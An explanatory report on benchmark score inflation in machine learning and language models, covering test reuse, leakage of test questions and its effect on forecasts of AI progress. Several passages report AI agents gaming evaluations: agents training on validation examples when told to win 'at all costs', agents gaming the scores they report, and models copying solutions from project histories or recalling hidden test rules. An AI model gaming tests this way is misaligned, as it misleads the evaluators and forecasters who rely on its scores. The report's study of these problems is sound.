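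*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these 34, the average gap across all submissions was within two percentage points, and neither score tended to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had a flaw, such as a split that was not random, data from only seven people, or a public or private test set of about 100 to 200 examples. The most popular contest received more than 35,000 submissions and still showed no large gap.

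The best entries showed signs of mild overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, public scores for the top tenth of submissions were about one point too high. Across the four largest contests, gaps too large to be explained by chance were also more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

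Contestants can overfit if they set out to. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, one team tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, though the top ten scores were close together.

### New reading-comprehension questions

These results from images and short contests might not hold for language. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues therefore rebuilt SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They drew 48 new articles from the original list of 10,000, used the text as it stood in 2016, and paid online workers to write 7,938 new questions under nearly the original instructions.

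Researchers ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on both the original test set and a rebuilt one. SQuAD's F1 score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores on the two tests differed by 1.5 points on average, and each additional point on the original test corresponded to 0.92 points on the new one.

This slope is below 1, as expected under adaptive overfitting. The leading model, XLNet, lost almost 3 points, while an older model lost only 0.7. However, the researchers also took both tests, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4. They had never tuned anything to the old test but lost about as much as XLNet, so the new questions were probably slightly harder to answer perfectly. The points also lay close to a straight line, whereas Miller and colleagues had expected overfitting to flatten the trend at the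 top.

The comparison did expose cheating on SQuAD, which has a development set with public answers. Three models scored far better on that set than their test scores implied, because their developers had trained them directly on it.

Changing the subject matter affected scores much more than reusing the test did. On questions written in the same way about new sources, models lost an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Treating SQuAD scores as a measure of general reading ability would therefore have led to a larger forecasting error than ignoring adaptive overfitting.

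### What the results mean for a trend line

Inflated scores can distort a trend in two ways. A level bias stays the same size over time, so it raises every score without changing the rate of progress. A slope bias grows over time, which makes progress look faster than it is. In the rebuilt tests, the overall level of the scores changed, but most of the measured progress remained.

The table compares the strongest and weakest of the models the researchers highlighted. The slope is the gain on the new test per unit of gain on the old one. The published slopes use all the models and raw points. The log-odds slopes are approximate because they use only the two models shown.

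| Test | Strongest model, old → new | Weakest model, old → new | Published slope | Slope in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4 → 95.5 | 85.6 → 73.1 | 1.69 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 82.9 → 72.2 | 35.1 → 24.1 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | 99.76 → 99.68 | 97.05 → 96.81 | – | 0.92 |
| SQuAD | 95.1 → 92.3 | 77.2 → 76.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which harder questions alone can explain why the CIFAR-10 slope is so far above 1 in raw points. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but no more varied in difficulty, every model's score falls by the same distance on the scale Φ⁻¹(score). The strongest and weakest CIFAR-10 models both fall by 0.45 on this scale. Because Φ flattens near the top, the same shift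 lowers a score of 98% by far fewer raw points than a score of 86%.

Forecasters who extrapolate from a single benchmark often use log-odds, which stretch the top of the scale further. On that scale, all four slopes are below 1, and progress on the new tests is 4 to 25% smaller than on the old ones. Adaptive overfitting could explain some of that difference, but so could ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, which cap the scores of the best models. Human scores on SQuAD suggest that this happened there. The studies rule out the possibility that years of progress on these tests were an illusion, but they don't rule out a slope bias of several per cent.

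### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for the gap between these results and the worst-case theory.

One is that models are similar, as Hardt and Recht point out. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas the figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the standard calculation, about 257,000 models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images before any score is likely to be off by more than one point, and similarity raises that number fourfold.

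Similarity between models is well documented, and Mania and colleagues also found it among models from large automated searches. But the fourfold figure applies to models chosen without looking at the test set. When test scores guide the choice of the next model, their guarantee improves only if every model the developer might have reached closely resembles one of a small set. Their calculations for ImageNet don't show that this condition holds.

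Another explanation is that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit, as Feldman and colleagues proved. This may limit overfitting on ImageNet, but it can't be the main reason, because researchers also found little overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten labels, and in the 40 of 120 Kaggle contests that used a measure designed for yes-or-no classification.

Researchers may also respond only to clear gains, in effect following Blum and Hardt's Ladder method. This fits how researchers describe their work, but the replication studies recorded the finished models and not the decisions that led to them. Recht and colleagues said their results gave little reason to prefer this explanation over the alternative that the models came from a limited range.

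Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, suggest that successful models take very little information to describe. They imagine an expert who knows all the research from before the test was created but nothing discovered since. If a k-bit message lets this expert rebuild a model, the message can carry at most k bits of information about the test. There are only 2^k such messages, so the union bound limits how much reusing a test of n questions can inflate the model's score to about √(k/n), up to a constant.

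A model's millions of parameters don't count towards k, because the expert can train a new copy from different random starting values. Well-known older techniques take only a few words to describe, but a technique invented after the test needs a full explanation, since it might have become popular because it raised scores on that test.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a message for ResNet-152, a leading ImageNet model from 2015, and estimated its length at 426 bits. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. Under their bound, its true error is at most 7.39%. The 426-bit estimate assumes the expert already knew AlexNet, an earlier model. Without that assumption, and with a less generous way of counting words, the message grows to 1,032 bits and the bound rises to 9.49%.

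The limit based on short descriptions is a considerable improvement on worst-case theory, which gives no useful limit for a test reused this often. But it still allows the true error to be well over 1.5 times the measured error. Short descriptions can therefore explain why scores did not become meaningless, but not why the inflation was so small. Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several explanations, which seems right.

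### Tuning every model on the test set

The replication studies had to infer how developers had used the old tests. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, instead ran an experiment in which they controlled how the test was used. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how much each training step changes the model. Developers are supposed to choose them using a validation set, which is separate from the test set, but many use the test set itself.

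The experiment covered two image or signal tasks and three language tasks, with eight kinds of model on each. In every run, the researchers split the data afresh and trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores. With 30 runs for each kind of model on each task, they trained 36,000 models.

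Making selections based on test-set scores inflated those scores for all 40 combinations of model and task. The average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D (a small artificial dataset modelled on MNIST) and 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the score differences within those pairs were much smaller than the noise. The slope of test-tuned scores against validation-tuned scores was between 0.91 and 1.02, so tuning on the test set raised all the scores by nearly the same amount.

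That result depends on everyone tuning equally. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival they had not really beaten. Unequal tuning could also distort a trend line. If developers tune to a benchmark more heavily as it becomes famous, later scores include a gain that earlier ones lack, which biases the slope of the trend as well as its level.

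The experiment also covers only the mildest kind of reuse. Each combination of settings was chosen at random, and scores were used only to make the final choice. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

### Research agents that never get tired

An AI research agent writes code, trains a model, reads the score and uses it to decide what to try next, and it can repeat this hundreds of times. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus to measure overfitting and to test the short-description explanation directly.

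An "explorer" agent used scores from a validation set to improve a model on each of eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The researchers also kept a holdout set that the agent never saw or received scores on. Validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, over as many as several hundred attempts.

Next, another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a short prompt. A fresh agent received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. With prompts of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's performance at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. For one language model with about 30 non-standard design choices, performance held up with a 16-token prompt but fell sharply with 8 tokens.

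The researchers also tested an explorer that was told only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on the holdout data as explorers given exact scores. This supports the idea that clear gains carry most of the useful information. It shows that exact scores are unnecessary, but not that human researchers ignore them.

These agents overfitted badly under different conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". On several tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Agents often trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from short prompts could not reproduce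 the results from any of those 38 checkpoints, but failed on only 6 of the other 64.

The reassuring part of the study does not rule out overfitting that the field had already built up. Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert, Claude was trained on years of research that used these same datasets. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation and holdout sets also appear to be two halves of the familiar public test set, since their sizes add up to it. Comparing the two scores would miss any earlier overfitting, because it would raise both equally. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work on data collected after the model's training ended.

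Whether more trials weaken the reassurance depends on how agents use the scores. If agents only picked the best of many equally good models with independent errors, going from 30 trials to 30,000 would raise the inflation from about two standard errors to about four. The same increase in trials would multiply the inflation by about 32 if each attempt exploited the earlier scores as effectively as possible. The agents' results with score-only feedback look much closer to the first case, as do the 35,000 submissions to one Kaggle contest.

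Agents may also explore less widely than the number of trials suggests. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran hundreds of experiments over several weeks but tended to stay close to early successes and took fewer risks after a bold attempt failed. This wastes effort, but it probably also produces similar models, which limits overfitting.

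Some evidence points the other way. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses agents that enter old Kaggle contests and choose their final entry by validation score. In earlier experiments, choosing by test score instead raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to repeated use of the validation set and to agents gaming the scores they report, and adds that programming errors can also inflate scores. The gap overstates the effect of these problems, however, because choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

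The size of the test may matter more than the number of trials. The rebuilt tests originally had about 10,000 questions or more, whereas METR's original set has 170 tasks. If 30 equally good models each get about half the answers right, luck raises the best score by about one percentage point on a test of 10,000 questions and about eight on a test of 170. Both figures would be smaller if the models made similar mistakes. Agents with access to the questions and a strong incentive to score well could inflate their scores much more on either test, as the agents told to win at all costs did.

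## How far language models' scores fall on fresh tests

Most of the models in the rebuilt-test studies learned from a fixed set of training examples that came with the benchmark. Developers now train language models on text from across the web, where people post test questions and answers. Developers seldom publish a full list of what they collected, and they also train their models on the kinds of tasks that popular benchmarks contain. Benchmarks once influenced models mainly through developers' choices, but they can now also influence the training data.

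The rewards for a high score are also greater than they were on ImageNet, where an extra point could earn a researcher a publication. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies use coding scores to promote new models and that other companies use them to decide which tools to buy. An extra point on a coding benchmark can therefore bring in customers.

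In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately cheated by training very small language models on the public test questions of HELM Lite's ten benchmarks. One model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 80.9% for the best genuine model on the leaderboard. It scored below 3% on the nine benchmarks it had not trained on. Leading language models' scores don't fall this far on new questions, so leakage can't account for most of their scores. It could still add several points, and it could add more to newer models than to older ones.

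### Separating inflation from difficulty

The public-to-fresh gap is a model's score on the exposed test minus its score on a fresh test of equal difficulty. As the rebuilt image tests showed, researchers have to correct for differences in difficulty before they can attribute a fall in scores to inflation.

The most direct correction uses models that developers finished before the exposed benchmark came out. These models can't have trained on its questions or practised for its format, and nobody can have chosen them by their scores on it. If they also do worse on the fresh test, the new questions are harder. The gap is whatever a newer model loses beyond that:

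gap = (newer model's old-test score − its fresh-test score) − (older model's old-test score − its fresh-test score)

Suppose an older model scores 40% on the exposed test and 36% on the fresh one, while a newer model scores 85% and 75%. The newer model's score fell by 10 points and the older model's by 4, a difference of 6 points. In log-odds, however, the older model's fall is equivalent to a fall from 85% to 82.7%, so the newer model's fresh score is nearly 8 points lower than it would be if both models had fallen equally on that scale.

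This control works less well on hard benchmarks, because older models may score close to zero on both versions, which leaves little room for a drop. Companies also withdraw old models, so researchers can't always run them. And a model older than a benchmark may still have learned some of its contents, for example if the benchmark's makers collected real bug fixes from public software projects.

Researchers can also compare the difficulty of two tests by giving both to people, as Miller and colleagues did with SQuAD, or they can split one set of questions at random and publish only half. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a third method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a question depends on, for example, logical reasoning or scientific knowledge, and had a language model apply them to 16,108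 questions. Two tests with similar ratings should be about equally hard, but only if the rubrics capture what makes their questions difficult.

### A new copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, published in 2021. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues described a fresh version, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write roughly 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and matched these to the old ones on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

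The largest falls in score were about 8 percentage points. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models showed little or no fall. Models tended to lose more if they assigned a high probability to the text of the original GSM8K questions, which suggests that they had seen some of those questions in training. That relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation in the models' rankings, so leakage was probably not the only cause.

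People found the two sets about equally hard, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The older-model control would have added little, because general-purpose language models from before 2021 could solve very few of these problems. The record-setting models lost the least, which is reassuring for forecasters who follow only those models. But their GSM8K scores were already close to 100%, where even a large change in log-odds moves the score by only a few points.

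### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied a kind of score inflation that a fresh test would not reveal. They compared more than fifty openly available base models (language models that have not yet been trained further to act as assistants), dividing them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

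At equal training computation, the newer models beat the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and by more than twice that on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for each test and measured the scores again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models no longer had a statistically significant advantage at equal computation.

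This is most likely because the newer models had already received more training targeted at the test. A forecaster who plotted MMLU scores by release date would have mistaken the spread of such training for growth in general ability.

This is the clearest evidence of a slope bias in language-model scores, because the later models had received more of the practice that inflates scores. Models trained with more computation still scored higher after all the models had been given practice, and developers were increasing computation quickly, so not all the progress was illusory. But the newer models' apparent advantage over older ones trained with the same computation disappeared. The leading AI companies keep their models' parameters private, so outsiders usually can't repeat this experiment on the models that set records.

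### Public and private halves of one test

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) split their test at random, so they did not have to match the two halves for difficulty. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in which a model must choose software tools, such as a web search or a database, and combine their results into an answer. The company Scale AI published 500 of the tasks with worked solutions and kept the other 500 private.

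Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public half. The gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, averaging 8.4 for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open-source models. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of leakage, and the details support their caution.

A random split makes the two halves equally hard on average, but any one split can leave one half easier. With 500 tasks in each half and pass rates around 65%, chance alone gives the gap between a model's scores on the two halves a standard error of about 3 points. An easier public half would have raised nearly every model's gap, so the 19 positive results are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The average gap was about 6 points, or two standard errors, which chance could produce, though not often.

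Luck with the split explains the differences between developers less easily, because all the models took the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 Pro can serve as an older-model control, because it came out in June 2025, before Scale AI had published the tasks, and so could not have trained on the public half. Its gap was at least 7.0 points, the smallest among OpenAI's models. OpenAI's newer models had gaps of at most 9.6 points, so exposure to the tasks explains no more than 2.6 points, which is well within the range of chance. A more likely cause is that OpenAI's models share strengths that happened to suit the public half.

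The gaps also didn't increase with the models' overall pass rates, as they would have if the best models had gained the most from exposure. On this evidence, a gap of 8 points between public and private questions can arise with little or no inflation. But the comparison would miss some inflation. Bandi and colleagues report scores based on both halves, so developers who repeatedly adjusted their models in response to those scores would raise results on the private tasks too. General practice at using tools would also help on both halves.

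### New questions of a different kind

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, found much larger differences. They automatically generate fresh tests, called ArxivRollBench, from new research papers and keep them private until use. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the passage that comes next.

They compare a model's public score P with its private score Q using

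2(P − Q) / (P + Q)

and average this over several subjects. A result of 0 means the scores are equal, and 1 means the public score is three times the private one. The 14 models for which they report this figure ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, which corresponds to public scores between 1.6 and 5.8 times as high as private ones. The Phi and Qwen families had the highest values. Liang and colleagues also report that the figure rose in some families as newer models came out, and they interpret this as growing overestimation.

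Those numbers are weak evidence about score inflation because the public and private tests differ in both kind and difficulty. The public tests cover facts, mathematics and reasoning, while the private ones require models to reconstruct passages of text. Some private scores are also well below the 25% or so that a model would get by guessing on the sentence-ordering questions, which have four options. Phi-2 scored about 25%, but the newer Phi-3-mini scored 3 to 7%. Qwen3-8B scored around 30%, but the larger Qwen3-14B scored only about 5%.

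Difficult questions alone can't make a model do that much worse than guessing. The researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, and accepted only exact matches. A model that explained its reasoning first or used the wrong format would have got no credit. Some of the apparent growth in overestimation may therefore come from newer models giving wordier answers.

The private tests do reflect ability to some extent, since their rankings of the models correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. To measure score inflation with this comparison, researchers would need to run models that predate the public benchmarks and see whether they showed the same difference.

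### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

Slightly changing existing questions keeps the old and new tests much more similar. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks based on public software projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers limited leakage by writing the tasks from scratch and never contributing the solutions to those projects. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames.

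Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reran the comparison on two Chinese models, using the same software setup for the original and altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

The drop could have several causes. The models may have trained on the original tasks or close imitations of them, and then repeated the familiar solution despite the change. They may also be bad at following unusual instructions, which would be a real weakness rather than a sign that the original scores were inflated. Or the altered tasks may simply be harder, since an extra requirement gives a model one more way to fail. Nobody has published results for a model that predates DeepSWE, so these causes haven't been separated. Unless the changes made the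 tasks easier, familiarity with the specific tasks added at most about 13 to 16 points to these two models' scores.

The comparison doesn't show whether newer models are more affected. The two models' drops differ by only 2.5 points, or about two tasks out of 89, and neither model is a predecessor of the other.

### Models that know the hidden rules

Another study of Kimi did compare a newer model with an older one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Schaeffer and Räuker, November 2026) used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer, with hidden tests that check the result. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule.

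Qin and colleagues repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a language model to look for hidden rules in transcripts of the models solving tasks. It found a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and on one for K3. When the researchers began each model's reasoning with a request to list its instructions, a hidden rule appeared on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and on 6 for K3.

A model can sometimes guess a hidden rule. In a task that involves harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this example alone would not prove much. K3's six cases suggest how often a match might come from guessing or from a mistake by the language model judging the transcripts. But guessing doesn't explain why K3.1 Pro kept following a rule after the task contradicted it, or why it listed hidden rules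 so much more often than K3.

The evidence suggests that leakage increased from one version to the next. Leakage that keeps increasing would produce a slope bias, but two versions from one developer are not enough to establish an industry-wide trend. The results also do not show how many points the hidden rules were worth. To measure that, researchers would need to compare both versions on tasks with new hidden rules.

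### Counting leaked questions as wrong

Qin and colleagues looked for leakage in base models too. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote the next questions in the test set, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the programming problems.

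A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or background text, and the reference answer. The match could differ in capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases and equivalent answers didn't count. For programming problems, the code had to match the benchmark's own solution, not just work. Questions that appeared in the model's input were excluded, because copying them wouldn't show that they had leaked.

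The rule still produces some false alarms on WinoGrande, the old benchmark that anchors Epoch's capability index. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can produce the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of leakage.

Next, they marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. The averages fell by 1.3 points for Hy3-preview-Base, 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, 5.0 for MiMo-V2.5-Base and 16.6 for ERNIE, which dropped from first (85.2) to last (68.6) among the four.

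These falls measure how many correct answers were to leaked questions, not how many of those answers the model would have got wrong without the leak. For instance, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, so its score under this rule could not exceed 19.9%, however good it was at arithmetic.

As a rough check, we can use the published figures to calculate the model's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce. The adjusted score counts only correct answers to those questions, so we divide it by their share of the test.

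| Model and benchmark | Questions reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| ERNIE, HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| MiMo, HumanEval | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | about 98% |

ERNIE scored about 5 points lower on the GSM8K questions it did not reproduce than on GSM8K as a whole. This gap is a far more plausible estimate of how much leakage inflated its score than the 74 points it lost when the researchers marked the leaked questions wrong. On the other benchmarks, accuracy without the leaked questions was almost the same as the original score.

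This check can underestimate the effect because a model may have trained on questions that it didn't write out, which would inflate its accuracy on those too. On HumanEval, the check leaves only six questions for ERNIE. GSM1k is a better remedy because its makers wrote the problems after the original test had spread, although any that have since been published can leak too.

All four base models are recent, so the comparison can't show whether leakage has grown over time. The claim of acceleration in the paper's title rests largely on the two Kimi versions and ERNIE's unusually high figures. The other three models show that leakage varies greatly between companies. A developer that removes test questions from its training data may have almost none in the same year that a competitor has a great deal.

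### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 problems based on real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed an earlier version and removed problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

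OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

One was that the tests rejected correct solutions. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that the report didn't ask for. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty ones, about 82, make up 16% of the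 benchmark's 500 problems. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score no more than about 84%.

The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software project's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement.

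This is good evidence that leakage occurred and helped on some tasks, but OpenAI didn't measure how far scores would fall on new problems of the same kind. The older-model control would also be hard to use here, because the fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, a harder test from Scale AI in which contamination checks had found fewer and milder cases of leakage. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that leading models were approaching the maximum score on the older benchmark.

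OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in July 2026, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already removed the test from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. New tasks with the same setup would not have prevented the copying.

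Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of its audits and leakage checks, with a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. A second score for SWE-bench Verified would help show which way the trend is biased. Impossible tasks hold back the best models most, because those models have solved nearly everything else. This makes recent progress look too slow. Leaked fixes make it look too fast if newer models have seen more of them. OpenAI's audit found both problems but did not measure their effects on the same models over time, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

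## How an inflated score moves a predicted date

An inflated score overstates a model's progress. If the inflation equals the gain from four months of real progress, a forecaster who extends the trend from that score will predict a date for reaching the threshold that is four months too early. If the inflation also grows over time, the trend line will be too steep, and the error will depend on how far away the threshold is.

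### Two formulas

Let A(t) be the true ability of the best model at time t, on a scale where it rises by a steady s units a month. One unit could be a doubling of the time horizon or a step of 1 in log-odds. The measured score M(t) is the true ability plus a bias:

M(t) = A(t) + B(t)

With a level bias, B(t) is a constant b, so the measured line runs parallel to the true one and b units above it. If true ability is D units short of the threshold, it will get there in D/s months, but the measured line gets there in (D − b)/s months. The forecast is therefore early by

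b / s

The distance D has dropped out. A level bias costs the same number of months whether the threshold is one year away or ten.

With a slope bias, the inflation starts at zero and grows by r units a month, so the measured line rises at s + r. Let D now be the true distance to the threshold when the inflation began. Counting from that moment, true ability reaches the threshold after D/s months and the measured line after D/(s + r) months. The forecast is early by

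D/s − D/(s + r) = D·r / (s(s + r))

If the unit is a doubling of the time horizon, the true doubling time is 1/s and the measured one is 1/(s + r). The error is D multiplied by the difference between them.

The slope-bias error does not shrink as the date approaches. A forecaster who refits the trend line every month, using only scores from after the inflation began, will get the same wrong date each time as long as the inflation keeps growing at the same rate. A forecast may therefore look well confirmed after two years only because it has not changed.

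Both formulas assume that true ability rises at a constant rate, which is only roughly right for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a slightly inflated success rate in that range could multiply a model's horizon several times. But genuine progress also raised horizons through that range quickly, so the error in months would be much smaller than you would expect from the number of doublings. Dividing a bias by the speed of the trend near the model in question is therefore safer than dividing it by the long-run average speed.

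### Time horizons that are too long

If a measured horizon is twice its true length, the forecast date is too early by one doubling time. That is 3.6 months at the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026, and about 7 months at the 207-day doubling time Kwa and colleagues reported. The same inflation shifts the predicted date less when progress is faster, because real ability reaches the inflated score sooner.

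| Horizon too long by a factor of | Doublings | Months early, 3.6-month doubling | Months early, 207-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| 18 | 4.2 | 15 | 28 |

Several of these factors correspond to known uncertainties unrelated to reuse. ErnestScribbler calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human working time were all too high, or all too low, by as much as individual people's times typically differ. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, equal to one to two months of progress at the current pace.

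The largest factors come from whose working time is counted. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a threshold of "one month of work" means a maintainer's month, but the horizons are measured in contractors' time, the threshold therefore arrives 8 to 15 months later at the current pace. A twofold inflation from reuse would be modest by comparison.

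Kwa and colleagues wrote that their conclusion would hold even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. They could say this because a tenfold level error, at their doubling time, moves the date by less than two years, and they were predicting only that AI agents would do days or weeks of software work within a decade. A developer who has to finish a safeguard before a particular model comes out can tolerate a much smaller error in the date.

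### When the trend is too steep

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much of the current trend is inflation. Suppose the measured doubling time is 3.6 months, the true one is 4.5 months, and the measured horizon is five doublings short of the threshold. Five doublings is a factor of 32, roughly the gap between a five-hour horizon and a month of work. The forecaster predicts that the horizon will reach the threshold in 5 × 3.6 = 18 months.

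If today's measured horizon is correct, five true doublings remain and will take 22.5 months, so the forecast is 4.5 months early. This could happen if someone measured the latest model on a fresh test but kept the slope of the old trend line.

Now suppose the inflation has been building for two years. The measured line rose by 24/3.6 = 6.7 doublings, while true ability rose by 24/4.5 = 5.3. Today's measured horizon is therefore 1.3 doublings too long, a factor of about 2.5, and the threshold is 6.3 true doublings away. Those doublings will take 28.5 months, so the forecast is 10.5 months early. Six of those months come from the inflated starting point and 4.5 from the slope. A single accurate measurement of today's best model would remove the six months, even if the forecaster learned nothing about the slope.

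The size of the error also depends on the fitting period. The 10.5-month figure applies if the forecaster uses only the two inflated years. If the forecaster fitted one straight line to six years of evenly spaced models, with only the last two years inflated, the line would include about a quarter of the extra slope. The fitted doubling time would be 4.2 months, the line would pass below the latest points, and the forecast would be about 5 months early. A long baseline therefore roughly halves the error in this example. But if the recent steepening were genuine, a long baseline would give a date that was too late, and the forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

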